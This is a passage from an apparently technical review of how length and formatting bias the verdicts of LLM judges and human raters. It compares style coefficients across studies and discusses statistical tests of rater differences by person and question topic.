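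The prompt also affects the length score. When Soumik asked for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict, GPT-4o's score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06. With a prompt that combined reasoning, a scoring rubric and both orders, all five scores were positive, from +0.14 for Claude to +0.56 for Llama. Cochran's Q then gives p ≈ 0.2, although this value is too high if the prompt produced many ties. A length coefficient thus depends on both the model and the prompt, so an analyst who changes the prompt has to estimate it again.

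A preference for Markdown could be reasonable if formatting makes answers easier to read. To check this, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 83% for Claude, 73% for Llama and 53% for GPT-4o. The two people agreed on only 53% of the pairs, little more than chance, and the interval around their average is about 13 points either way. Most of the judge models favoured Markdown much more than these readers did, even compared with the upper end of that interval, 70%. The result for Llama is the least certain, because it had a net preference for Markdown of 0.70 on the 30 pairs, where it chose prose only 3% of the time, but 0.40 over all pairs in both orders. The original pairs always put Markdown first, so a preference for the first position may have raised the figure for the 30 pairs.

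### Coefficients for fifteen judges

Xu and colleagues tested more judges and varied style independently of quality. Each pool in their main experiment had 30 lists of true and false statements, like those in their paired renderings, some elaborate and others terse. Each judge compared every pair in both orders, for 870 verdicts per pool. The table lists the style coefficient for elaboration and the share of the five best texts that a ranking recovered without style correction.

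| Judge model | Pools | Style coefficient | Best texts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10 | +1.78 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder-7B | 10 | +1.45 | 0.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3 | +1.32 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 5 | +1.00 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | +0.98 | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 3 | +0.63 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | +0.46 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 2 | +0.44 | 1.00 |
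| GPT-4.1 | 3 | +0.38 | 1.00 |
| Phi-4 | 10 | +0.34 | 0.86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | +0.22 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 | +0.14 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | +0.05 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 5 | −0.98 | 0.12 |

The individual values depend on the prior, as explained in the previous section, so +0.46 does not measure how biased Claude Sonnet 4.6 is. Comparisons between judges are more informative because the prior and the style feature were the same for every judge, and the pools overlapped. It is reasonable to conclude that Llama-3.1-8B favours elaboration more than Phi-4 does.

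Similar style coefficients can have different consequences. DeepSeek-chat's coefficient was +1.00 and GPT-4o-mini's was +0.98, but DeepSeek-chat's uncorrected verdicts recovered 80% of the best texts and GPT-4o-mini's only 56%. A judge that responds strongly to quality can make fewer mistakes due to style than a judge with the same style coefficient that responds weakly to quality. At the other extreme, DeepSeek-Coder hardly distinguished true statements from false ones. The prior does not explain its negative coefficient, because when Xu and colleagues used paired renderings, the coefficient was about −1.2 and barely changed with the strength of the penalty on quality.

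The number of pools limits which differences between judges can be established. Verdicts within a pool share the same 30 texts, so a test of whether a result would hold for new texts should treat each pool as one observation. An exact permutation test on n pools can't give a p-value below 2/2ⁿ, which is 0.25 for three pools and 0.063 for five. Two judges therefore need at least six pools in common for the test to distinguish them at the 5% level, and only Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-Coder and Phi-4 have that many. The ordering of the larger commercial models, most of which lie between 0 and 0.6, is only suggestive.

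Gemini 2.5 Pro has a near-neutral coefficient here but was one of the two judges that most favoured length in Soumik's test. Xu and colleagues used only one pool for it, so chance may explain part of the difference. The materials also differed, and a judge can favour extra text in one kind of material and ignore it in another. Soumik expanded very short answers to open questions, while Xu and colleagues added clauses to lists of factual statements, most of which a strong judge can check.

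### An audit that found almost no length effect

Norman and colleagues got a much more reassuring result when they audited 21 judge models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They found "verbosity bias" below 0.011 for every model, and only GPT-4o-mini (0.0103), Mixtral 8x22B (0.0084) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (0.0067) exceeded 0.005. The audit included all five of Soumik's judges.

For the audit, Norman and colleagues used ordinary answers rather than controlled pairs. The answers came from MT-Bench, a benchmark with 2,391 comparisons that human experts had also judged. They defined verbosity bias as the Pearson correlation between the difference in length, len(A) − len(B), and the judge's verdict. They credit this measure to Dubois and colleagues, but Dubois and colleagues used a regression.

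A correlation looks small next to a style coefficient partly because the two are on different scales. Suppose z is the length gap in standard deviations and P(A wins) = σ(γz). For small γ, this is about 1/2 + γz/4, so the covariance between the verdict (1 or 0) and z is about γ/4. The verdict has a standard deviation of about 1/2, so the correlation is about γ/2. GPT-4o-mini's correlation of 0.0103 therefore corresponds to a coefficient of about 0.02, or 2% higher odds for one standard deviation of extra length, which is still a tiny effect. The LMSYS coefficient for human voters, 0.249, would correspond to a correlation of about 0.12.

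The audit and the controlled tests disagree partly because they measure different things. On ordinary answers, the correlation reflects both bias and any relation between length and quality. A preference for length would not show up if the longer MT-Bench answers tended to be slightly worse. But this can't be the whole explanation, because all 21 judges read the same answers, so judges with different preferences for length should still have different correlations. In Soumik's test, Llama's and Claude Sonnet 4's choices between longer and shorter answers imply log-odds of about 0.94 and −0.24. In the audit, their correlations are 0.0011 and 0.0035, which are almost equal and in the opposite order.

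A length preference might work mainly as a tie-breaker, affecting verdicts in controlled pairs but rarely deciding between answers that differ in correctness. Pearson correlation also assumes that the effect grows linearly with the length gap, so a few extremely long answers can hide an effect that levels off. The curve in Length-Controlled AlpacaEval allows for this levelling off. A third possibility is a processing error. The audit presents each pair in both orders, and if the sign of the length gap changed with the order but the coded verdict did not, the effects in the two halves would cancel out. Norman and colleagues don't describe this step in enough detail to rule that out, but they plan to release the individual judgments, so others could check.

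The audit also can't rank the judges by their preference for length. With 2,391 comparisons, a correlation has a sampling error of about 0.02, twice the largest correlation that Norman and colleagues found. Their result is good evidence that the raw difference in length predicted very few verdicts on MT-Bench under one prompt, with the models' reasoning switched off or kept to a minimum. It doesn't show that the judges treat padded and concise versions of an answer alike. Norman and colleagues caution against generalising beyond their setting, but they also recommend that validation under standard prompts no longer give verbosity bias a prominent place. The controlled pairs are evidence against that recommendation for judges such as Llama 3.3-70B.

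### When the worse answer has the more attractive style

A test with equal content can reach a ceiling. GPT-4o-mini chose the Markdown version in every one of Xu and colleagues' equal-content pairs, as it had with elaborate versions. Its net preference is then 1 and its log-odds are infinite, so the test can't show how much worse a formatted answer could be before the judge rejected it. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark that gives the attractive style to the worse answer.

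Zhou and colleagues began with pairs of answers in which people had chosen the better one. For the length test, Gemini 2.0 Flash shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one, changing as little else as possible. For the formatting test, it removed attractive formatting from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the rewritten pairs, and the researchers kept only those where its verdict still matched the human choice. This left 291 of 500 pairs for length and 304 for formatting. The bias sensitivity rate is the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewrite.

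| Judge | Correct verdicts lost to length | Correct verdicts lost to formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-J-13B | 73.8% | 61.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66.0% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 41.2% | 22.4% |
| o4-mini | 30.5% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.5% | 17.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 15.5% | 20.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 13.0% | 12.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.2% | 22.1% |

These eight come from a set of 18 judges, which includes general chat models, models trained specifically to judge (such as Auto-J) and reward models (such as Skywork). The ranking of the judges again depends on the feature. Length misled o4-mini 19 points more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet (95% interval about 12 to 26), while formatting misled Claude 8 points more often than o4-mini (about 2 to 15). These intervals treat the two judges' verdicts as independent. Both exclude zero, so a correction suited to one of these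 judges would be wrong for the other, for both length and formatting.

Factors other than style also affect the rates. Shortening the better answer can remove some of what made it better, which makes the difference in quality harder to detect. The filter discards pairs that misled Gemini 2.5 Pro, so it favours judges that resemble that model. The rate also counts only changes from right to wrong, so a judge with unstable verdicts gets a positive rate even if style has no effect on it. Zhou and colleagues report changes in both directions for all twelve of their bias tests combined. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, which shows a clear pull towards the worse answer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the counts were 384 and 291, so much of its overall rate of 10.2% may be ordinary inconsistency.

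Training appears to matter as well as size. The two Skywork-Reward-V2 models have only 8 billion parameters, but lost fewer correct verdicts to length than the other five reward models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the Skywork models' general robustness to larger and better-filtered training data. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) likewise found length bias in three judges but not in a Skywork model, using mixed-effects regressions, which include random terms for groups of data.

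### Human raters as the baseline

When controlled pairs are unavailable, researchers can use human judgments of the same answers as a proxy for quality and test whether a judge model favours length more than people do. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *POLYRATING*. They estimated several style coefficients in one rating model, using human votes from Chatbot Arena and judge models' verdicts from another benchmark, WildBench.

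The length coefficient was 131 rating points for human voters and 252 for the judge models. The average effect of length was more similar, at 41 and 48 points, because the typical length gap was 0.31 units in the human-judged Arena data and 0.19 in the model-judged WildBench data. For scale, the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena were 50 points apart. More readable text gained 11 points with people and lost 4 with judge models, while position was worth about 3 points with people and 38 with judge models. However, the two groups judged different questions and answers, so these results can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the material. Dekoninck and colleagues also fitted one coefficient for all the judge models together, so the results don't show whether those models differ from one another.

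Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had people and judge models score the same answers. Nine language models each answered 596 prompts and then scored all the answers on six criteria, such as completeness and correctness. Three trained human raters scored every answer too. The study was mainly about whether models favour their own answers, but one check gave each judge a separate length term. Leaving out the terms for self-preference and for the criterion, the regression for judge j is

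judge's score = α + δ_j + β_j · (human score) + φ_j · tanh(relative length) + error

where δ_j allows for a lenient or strict judge, β_j is how closely the judge follows the human score, and φ_j is its response to length among answers that people scored equally. Longer answers received higher scores from the judge models, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human scores.

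This suggests that the judges favoured longer answers about as much as people did. The human raters may themselves have favoured length, in which case the regression would count the shared bias as quality. The average scores also mostly fell between 0.90 and the maximum of 1.0, which left little room for style to change them. A judge that gives nearly every answer top marks may still favour the longer one when it has to choose between two. The results from Spiliopoulou and colleagues are therefore weaker evidence about pairwise verdicts than about scoring answers one at a time.

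*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, found that in pairwise comparisons GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than human annotators did, and Llama 3.3-70B by 9.9 points more. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them slightly less than the annotators did, by 1.9 and 2.0 points. The Llama result agrees with Soumik's, although the two studies used different answers and methods.

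The comparisons that people called a tie are close to a natural version of the controlled test. When judge models chose a winner in these comparisons, they picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, averaged over the judges. This average ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish, so a coefficient that suits a judge in one language may not suit it in another. Leaving out three judges with low validity raised the average length bias from 4.7 to 6.5 points. Judges whose verdicts are nearly random have no consistent preference, so including them can make judge models as a group look less biased than the competent ones are.

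### Older and newer judges

Length preference is generally weaker in more capable models. Among Xu and colleagues' judges, the length coefficient falls from +0.98 for GPT-4o-mini to +0.38 for GPT-4.1 and +0.14 for GPT-5.1, and from +1.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to +0.22 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. However, Soumik found a higher length score for Gemini 2.5 Pro than for Flash, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, lost more correct verdicts to length than Selene-1-Mini, a judge with 8 billion parameters (30.5% against 23.9%). A new or expensive judge may therefore still need correction.

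Much of the evidence comes from models that their developers have since replaced. Soumik's paper appeared in 2026, but the experiments ran between April and June 2025. Spiliopoulou and colleagues' newest judges were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Zhou and colleagues tested no model from 2026. Norman and colleagues' audit extends to March 2026. Xu and colleagues included later models such as Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek-V4-pro, but with only one or two pools each. *PRIMEAPE* appeared in November 2026, but the four judges with its highest and lowest length scores are all older models.

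Comparing judges fairly requires giving them all the same tests. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) gives the same prompts to seven language-model judges and eight typed decision models, which are most similar to reward models. Its tests, data and metrics come from CALM, an earlier catalogue of judge biases. The other studies use different texts and measures, so an analyst can't apply their coefficients to a new judge. Estimating a new judge's net preference from 400 pairs takes 800 short verdicts, and the analyst can reuse the same pairs whenever the model or the prompt changes.

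## Testing whether human raters differ

Most people who vote on public sites give too few verdicts for researchers to estimate a separate length coefficient for each person, as they can for each judge model. Arena's January 2024 data contained 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each, according to *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026). Researchers can still test whether people differ by combining a little data from each of many people or by collecting many judgments from a few.

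### Comparing answers to the same prompt

The most direct evidence comes from PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people rated answers from 21 language models. Each person held a median of six conversations. At the start of each one, up to four models answered the same prompt, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed 29,347 of these ratings from 1,396 people. Their regression is

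rating = α + Σ β_k·x_k + μ + π + error

where α is a baseline for the conversation, x_k are twelve features of the answer, μ is the average standing of the model that wrote it and π is the effect of its position on the screen. The baseline absorbs everything that the answers in a conversation share, such as a difficult prompt or a generous rater. Each β therefore comes only from comparisons between answers that one person rated for one prompt. Length is the logarithm of the word count, and one unit of any feature is one standard deviation within conversations.

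Length had the largest effect of the twelve features. An answer one standard deviation longer received 5.56 more points, compared with 1.93 more for lists and headings and 2.14 fewer for refusals and disclaimers. Some of the length effect may reflect quality, since people also rated longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints. In later turns, where people compared two answers from the same model, longer answers still received 1.84 more points, so the effect isn't only a preference for models that write long answers.

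### How much the length weight varies

Chen, Zheng and Zhu then added random slopes at two levels. The effect of length for person i in conversation c becomes

β + b_i + d_ic

where b_i is the person's stable departure from the average and d_ic is a further departure in that conversation. Without the second term, one or two unusual conversations could look like a lasting preference. They also divided each person's ratings by that person's typical spread within conversations, because someone who uses the whole scale would otherwise seem to care more about length.

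On this scale, the average length weight is 0.23. Its standard deviation is 0.171 between people and also 0.171 between conversations with the same person. If the weights follow a normal distribution, the share of people whose own weight is negative is

P(0.23 + b_i < 0) = Φ(−0.23/0.171) = Φ(−1.35) ≈ 0.09

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. About 9% of people would then prefer shorter answers on average, and 95% of people would have weights between −0.11 and 0.57. In a single conversation both kinds of variation count, so the standard deviation is √(0.171² + 0.171²) = 0.24, and length would lower the rating in about 17% of conversations.

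The 9% figure depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. A mean of 0.23 and a standard deviation of 0.171 are compatible with anywhere from 0% to 36% of people preferring shorter answers. The share could be zero if, for example, most people had a weak preference for longer answers and a few had a very strong one. The data are therefore stronger evidence that people differ in how much they reward length than that some people penalise it.

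People also differed in how they responded to formatting. Lists and headings raised ratings by 1.93 points on average, with a standard deviation of 1.97 points between people. If these effects were normally distributed, about 16% of people would give lower ratings to answers with lists and headings. Variation between people was statistically significant for five of the twelve features after correction for multiple tests, and it was largest for length.

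Letting the weight on length vary between people improved the log-likelihood by about 51 nats, a likelihood-ratio statistic of 103. To see what chance could produce, Chen, Zheng and Zhu simulated 100 datasets in which everyone had the same length weight. The largest statistic was 5.7, and it rose only to 7.8 when some simulated people rated more erratically than others. Differences in prompts don't explain the result either. Length mattered more after long prompts, so people who usually write long prompts could appear to favor length more. But adjusting for this and for the type of conversation reduced the standard deviation of people's length weights only from 0.171 to 0.165.

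### Why individual estimates are so poor

If people have stable length weights, estimates from two halves of a person's conversations should agree. Chen, Zheng and Zhu split each person's conversations at random, estimated a slope from each half and correlated the two across people. The slopes were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of 0.018 for length and an average of 0.021 over the twelve features.

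They then repeated the procedure on simulated data with the same numbers of people, conversations and answers. In each simulation, the people had either no stable differences, differences of the estimated size, or differences twice as large.

| Feature | Observed correlation | Simulated, no differences | Simulated, estimated size | Simulated, twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.018 | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.133 |
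| Lists and headings | 0.036 | 0.002 | 0.025 | 0.071 |
| Refusals and disclaimers | 0.017 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.085 |
| Coherence | 0.048 | 0.004 | 0.018 | 0.062 |

Even if people differ as much as the regression estimates, the weights estimated from the two halves of the conversations should correlate at only 0.044 for length, because each estimate is so noisy. If τ is the standard deviation of the true weights and s is the typical error of an estimate from half the conversations, the expected correlation is τ²/(τ² + s²). A value of 0.044 implies that s is about 4.7 times τ. With errors that large, we can't reliably measure any one person's preference, but with more than a thousand people we can still detect that the estimates vary more than noise alone would produce.

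A typical history has about six conversations, so half of one has about three. As a rough estimate from the same formula, each person would need about 60 conversations, with roughly four rated answers in each, for true differences between people to account for half the variation in the individual estimates. Partial pooling can reduce the error by pulling each estimate toward the average, but with six conversations the result would depend little on the person's own ratings.

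The observed correlation of 0.018 does not confirm the differences between raters. With about 1,300 people, its sampling error is roughly 0.03, so it is consistent with both 0.001 and 0.044. It is evidence against differences twice as large as estimated.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu also estimated the variance between people directly from the covariance of the two halves, a method that requires fewer assumptions about the distribution but gave a less certain answer. For length, this moment estimate was 5.9 squared rating points, with a 95% interval from −10.2 to 19.9. The random-slope model's estimate of 19.3 (a standard deviation of 4.39 points) is barely inside that interval. If 5.9 were correct, the standard deviation would be 2.4 points around an average of 5.56, and only about 1% of people would prefer shorter answers. The evidence for stable differences therefore depends on the random-slope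 model. Its simulations make a false positive unlikely, but the size of the differences is much less certain than their existence.

Individual weights also did not improve predicted rankings. A pooled regression put 65.8% of answer pairs from held-out conversations in the right order. Replacing its feature weights with weights learned from each person's other conversations changed this by −0.02 percentage points (95% interval −0.18 to 0.14). A more flexible pooled model, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points. Individual weights slightly improved predictions of the ratings, but a verdict depends only on which answer ranks higher.

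### Requests, prompts and controversial topics

People's requests for shorter or longer answers predicted their length weight better than what they said they valued. Participants could comment in their own words after each conversation, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu used text rules to find these requests. The rules detected a request for shorter answers from 7% of people and for longer ones from 24%. For each person, the researchers calculated the share of other conversations with a request for shorter answers minus the share with a request for longer ones.

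When this score was one standard deviation higher, the length weight was 0.78 rating points lower. By extrapolation, someone who asked for shorter answers in every other conversation would have a weight 6.2 points lower, enough to cancel the average reward for length. The relation held when the score used only earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on comments people wrote after giving the ratings.

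This is still weak information about any one person. A shift of 0.78 against a standard deviation of 4.39 accounts for about 3% of the estimated variance between people. Judging by a sample that a human coder read, the rules probably caught only about a fifth of the requests, so better detection might raise the 3%. Adding the requests to the pooled regression improved its ordering of answers by 0.13 points (0.02 to 0.24). No other personal information gave an improvement whose interval lay above zero.

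Before their conversations, participants had also rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. The relative importance they gave these qualities did not detectably predict their length weight. Leaderboard operators who want to know whether a voter likes long answers would probably do better to ask about length directly. The voter's reply may also stay valid for some time. *PRISM-X* (2026) surveyed 530 of the participants again after about 22 months, and 92% agreed that their earlier description of how an AI should behave still represented their preferences. Participants saw their old description first, which may have encouraged agreement, and their response to length could change even if their description doesn't.

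The length weight also varied with the conversation, rising by 1.38 points for each standard deviation increase in prompt length. It was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics, and 0.96 points higher in conversations about the person's values, than in conversations on a subject of the person's own choosing. A longer answer on a controversial topic may cover more of the positions that a fair reply should mention, so the higher weight there doesn't necessarily mean more bias. The rated answers were fairly short, with a median of 57 words, and a length cap cut off about 13% of them mid-sentence.

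### Preferring different models is not the same as responding differently to style

Several studies show that people prefer different models, which is easy to mistake for a difference in style coefficients. With separate parameters for each person i, the log-odds of choosing A over B are

(β_A,i − β_B,i) + γ_i·z

People can differ in the strengths β_i, in the style coefficient γ_i, or in both. Differences in γ_i lead to different rankings if the analyst omits the style term. Suppose two people have length coefficients of 0.6 and −0.1, and a model usually writes answers one standard deviation longer than its rivals. The model will seem 0.7 stronger to the first person than to the second, even if both judge its content alike. But different rankings don't imply different values of γ_i, since people may also prefer a model for its tone, its knowledge or its willingness to answer.

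The confusion can also affect the PRISM slopes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu give each model one average standing across all raters, so someone who especially likes a model with long answers will appear to have a higher length weight. One could check this by fitting random slopes to the 17,908 later-turn pairs in which both answers come from the same model, since those slopes could not reflect a preference between models. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used these pairs only to check the average weights.

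### Rankings for individual Arena users

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked 20 models separately for each of 115 Chatbot Arena users who had cast at least 25 votes, then correlated each user's ranking with the global one. The average correlation was 0.04 when the rankings used Bradley-Terry and 0.43 when they used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts ratings after every vote. They conclude that aggregate rankings fail to capture the preferences of most users.

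Sampling noise could account for much of this. Users had an average of 59 queries, so with one vote per query each model takes part in about six of a user's comparisons. A Bradley-Terry strength estimated from six comparisons has a standard error of at least 0.85 in log-odds. Suppose every user agrees on the models' true strengths, and these have a standard deviation of 0.65, or about 113 points on the leaderboard's scale. A user's estimated strengths would then correlate with the true ones at no more than about

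0.65/√(0.65² + 0.85²) = 0.61

For a user with 25 votes, the limit would be about 0.44. Ties and uneven pairings lower both figures. The Elo result of 0.43 is therefore close to what users with identical preferences might produce. If the models' strengths were further apart, more of the gap would reflect real disagreement rather than noise.

The Bradley-Terry correlation is suspiciously low. Both correlations come from the same votes, and if users' preferences were unrelated to the global ranking, the Elo correlation would be near zero too. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths individual preferences toward the aggregate, but they calculated each user's Elo ratings from that user's votes alone, so other users' votes can't have moved them toward the global ranking. Bradley-Terry estimates become unstable when a model wins or loses all of its few comparisons, but a model that wins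 them all is usually a good one, so instability alone is unlikely to remove the whole correlation. There may be an error in how the rankings were fitted or matched.

Gârbacea and colleagues tested whether the correlations between individual users' rankings and the global ranking differ from zero. To test whether raters differ, it is more useful to compare those correlations with the ones expected if users differed only by noise. An analyst could estimate these by shuffling the votes among users, keeping each user's number of votes the same, and recalculating the rankings. Lower correlations for real users than for shuffled ones would suggest that raters differ.

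They also predicted users' ratings of the models from the topics and writing style of their queries, and reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. The test group had only 18 users, and the researchers chose the prediction models by their performance on that same group, so the gains are probably overstated. The predictions also used the style of the users' own prompts, which doesn't show how those users respond to long or heavily formatted answers.

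### Age and preferred models

Larger groups reduce the noise. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models. Their framework, HUMAINE, estimates an overall strength for each model, plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. It uses a hierarchical Bradley-Terry model that allows ties.

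A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. For example, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the United States and second in Britain among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Some of these differences are noise, because many of the lower-ranked models are statistically indistinguishable. But Petrova and colleagues collected similar numbers of comparisons for every group, so noise should affect all three categories about equally, and the larger differences by age are probably real.

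These are differences in which models people prefer. Petrova and colleagues did not estimate the effect of answer length, so older people might dislike Magistral's style or find its answers less useful. Adding length and its interaction with age to the regression on their public dataset would test whether the effect of length varies with age. In PRISM, letting the feature weights in the pooled regression vary with demographics and experience with AI lowered the share of correctly ordered pairs by 0.55 points (0.26 to 0.85). Age is therefore not yet a usable substitute for measuring a person's response to style.

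### Lawyers judging reversed lengths

The length reversal in *JudgmentBench* comes closer to a test of style. Twelve lawyers re-judged 300 pairs of answers to legal tasks that they had judged before. The worse answer in each pair had been shorter than the better one, and its new version was longer by about the same number of words. The better answer's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of the length effect L and leaves the effect of everything else, Q, unchanged, then

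0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L and 0.437 = 0.5 + Q − L

Subtracting gives L = 13.3 percentage points (95% interval 5.7 to 20.5), and adding gives Q = 7.0 points (0.7 to 13.2). About two-thirds of the original advantage was therefore associated with length. Some of that share may still reflect quality, since the longer versions may also be better.

The intervals also suggest that the lawyers differed. If the 300 judgments were independent, the uncertainty in the fall of 26.7 points would be about 8 points either way. The published interval, calculated by resampling whole lawyers, is about 15 points either way. The extra width means that judgments by the same lawyer tended to be correlated, as they would be if some lawyers responded to the reversal much more than others. There were only 12 lawyers, and they didn't all judge the same pairs, so this is weak evidence and doesn't show how much they differed.

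Seniority may be related to the difference. In the original comparisons, lawyers with four to seven years of experience chose the better answer 74.3% of the time, while those with at least 20 years, of whom there were only seven, chose it 55.7% of the time. The better answer was almost always the longer one, so the senior lawyers may have cared less about length or been less sensitive to the intended differences in quality.

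The size of the length gap made little difference. The lawyers chose the better answer in 64.0% of pairs with the smallest gaps (up to 337 words) and 65.7% of pairs with the largest (at least 962 words). A model in which the effect of length grows in proportion to the number of extra words would fit these raters badly.

### Readers and judge models on the same stories

In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English or psychology read the same 60 pairs of short stories. In each pair, one story came from a model trained to reason before answering (GPT-5 or DeepSeek-R1) and the other from a counterpart without that training (GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3). The readers chose the reasoning model's story 55.2% of the time on average, but individual rates ranged from 36.7% to 80%.

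Sampling error doesn't explain that range. Each reader judged 60 pairs, so the standard error of a reader's rate is about 6.4 points. The two extreme readers alone contribute about 23 to Cochran's Q, which has an expected value of 6 if all seven readers have the same underlying rate (p < 0.001). The readers also agreed on which story was better in only 51.9% of cases, about as often as if they had chosen at random.

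Five judge configurations, built from three language models, together preferred the reasoning model's story in 59 of the 60 pairs, or 98.3%. Individually, they chose the reasoning model in 87.4% to 98.8% of comparisons without a tie, averaged over five aspects of psychological depth. Their verdicts were much more uniform than the readers', partly because the researchers had selected the configurations for agreement with average human ratings. That criterion does not favor judges that reproduce disagreement among raters.

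Configurations can give uniform verdicts even when their preferences differ in strength. In log-odds, 87.4% and 98.8% are 1.9 and 4.4, a gap of 2.5, compared with a gap of 1.9 between the two extreme readers. The judge models could differ about as much as the readers did and still agree on nearly every pair, because all their preferences were strong and in the same direction.

The study measured how readers differed in their preferences among models and, in a further analysis, in the weight they gave to qualities such as authenticity and engagement. It did not estimate a separate style coefficient for each reader. Across all readers, stories with shorter sentences than the story they were paired with won more votes (a correlation of −0.59 between the difference in sentence length and the share of votes), and the judge models also gave shorter sentences higher scores on most aspects. Total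 length was of little use in explaining the readers' choices because the researchers had asked for stories of about 500 words. DeepSeek-R1's story was longer than DeepSeek-V3's in every pair, yet the readers chose it only 42.9% of the time, while the judge models chose it 95% of the time.

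## Testing whether question type and difficulty matter

A judge's response to style may also depend on the question. Someone who wants bullet points in a comparison of two laptops may not want them in a short story. To test this, an analyst sorts the questions into categories and estimates a separate style coefficient for each.

### Fitting a coefficient for each category

For judge j and question category k, the regression becomes

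P(A wins) = σ(β_A,k − β_B,k + (γ + u_j + v_k + w_jk)·z)

where γ is the average style coefficient, u_j is the judge's departure from it, v_k is the category's departure, and w_jk is anything peculiar to that judge on that category. The category needs no term outside the brackets. Both answers respond to the same question, so, as Zilinskas and colleagues point out, the topic alone can't predict which side wins.

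Each category needs its own strengths β. Otherwise a model that writes long answers and is unusually good at coding will inflate the length coefficient for coding. The gap z also needs the same unit in every category, because a standard deviation of length may be far fewer words in casual chat than in essays.

Separating u_j from v_k requires judges who have each judged questions from several categories. This is easy to arrange with judge models, but on public sites people vote on their own questions. If programmers cast most of the coding votes, an unusual coefficient for coding may be due to the programmers rather than the coding questions.

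The number of comparisons grows quickly, with five judges and five topics giving 25 cells and 50 contrasts between topics (ten pairs for each judge). As when comparing judges, it is safer to start with joint tests, one of whether all the v_k are zero and another of whether all the w_jk are zero. An analyst who then examines single contrasts can apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of contrasts, here lowering it from 0.05 to 0.001. Finding a significant effect in one category and not in another doesn't show that the two differ, since the second may have less data.

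### Markdown preference by judge and topic

Soumik's formatting test used ten questions on each of five topics, and judges saw every pair of answers in both orders. *Judging the Judges* reports the net preference for Markdown in each cell.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3-70B | GPT-4o | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 | +0.71 |
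| Coding and technical | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 | +0.57 |
| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Instruction following | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 | +0.56 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 | +0.06 |

Each cell has 20 verdicts but only ten questions. With n = 10, the earlier formula for the standard error of a net preference gives up to 0.32 for a score of 0 and 0.29 for a score of 0.40, so the 95% interval extends about 0.6 on either side of the score. For a score of +1.00, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading because a judge that chose Markdown on all ten questions could have a true rate of choosing it as low as 69%, or a net preference of 0.38.

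Claude Sonnet 4 shows the largest contrast, from +1.00 on mathematics to 0.00 on creative writing. A permutation test, which shuffles the 20 questions between the two topics, gives p ≈ 0.03 in the least favourable case, where Claude chose Markdown in both orders on five creative questions and prose in both orders on the other five. The p-value is much smaller if most of the creative verdicts were ties or changed with the order. The contrast is significant at the usual 0.05 level, but it meets the corrected threshold of 0.001 only if Claude chose Markdown in both orders on at most two of the ten creative questions. That number can't be worked out from the averages, but Soumik released the individual verdicts.

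GPT-4o's scores on factual questions (+0.40) and creative writing (−0.45) differ by 0.85, with a standard error of up to 0.40. This difference (p ≈ 0.04) is not significant after the correction. Soumik describes GPT-4o as preferring prose for coding and creative writing, but the intervals for both scores include zero.

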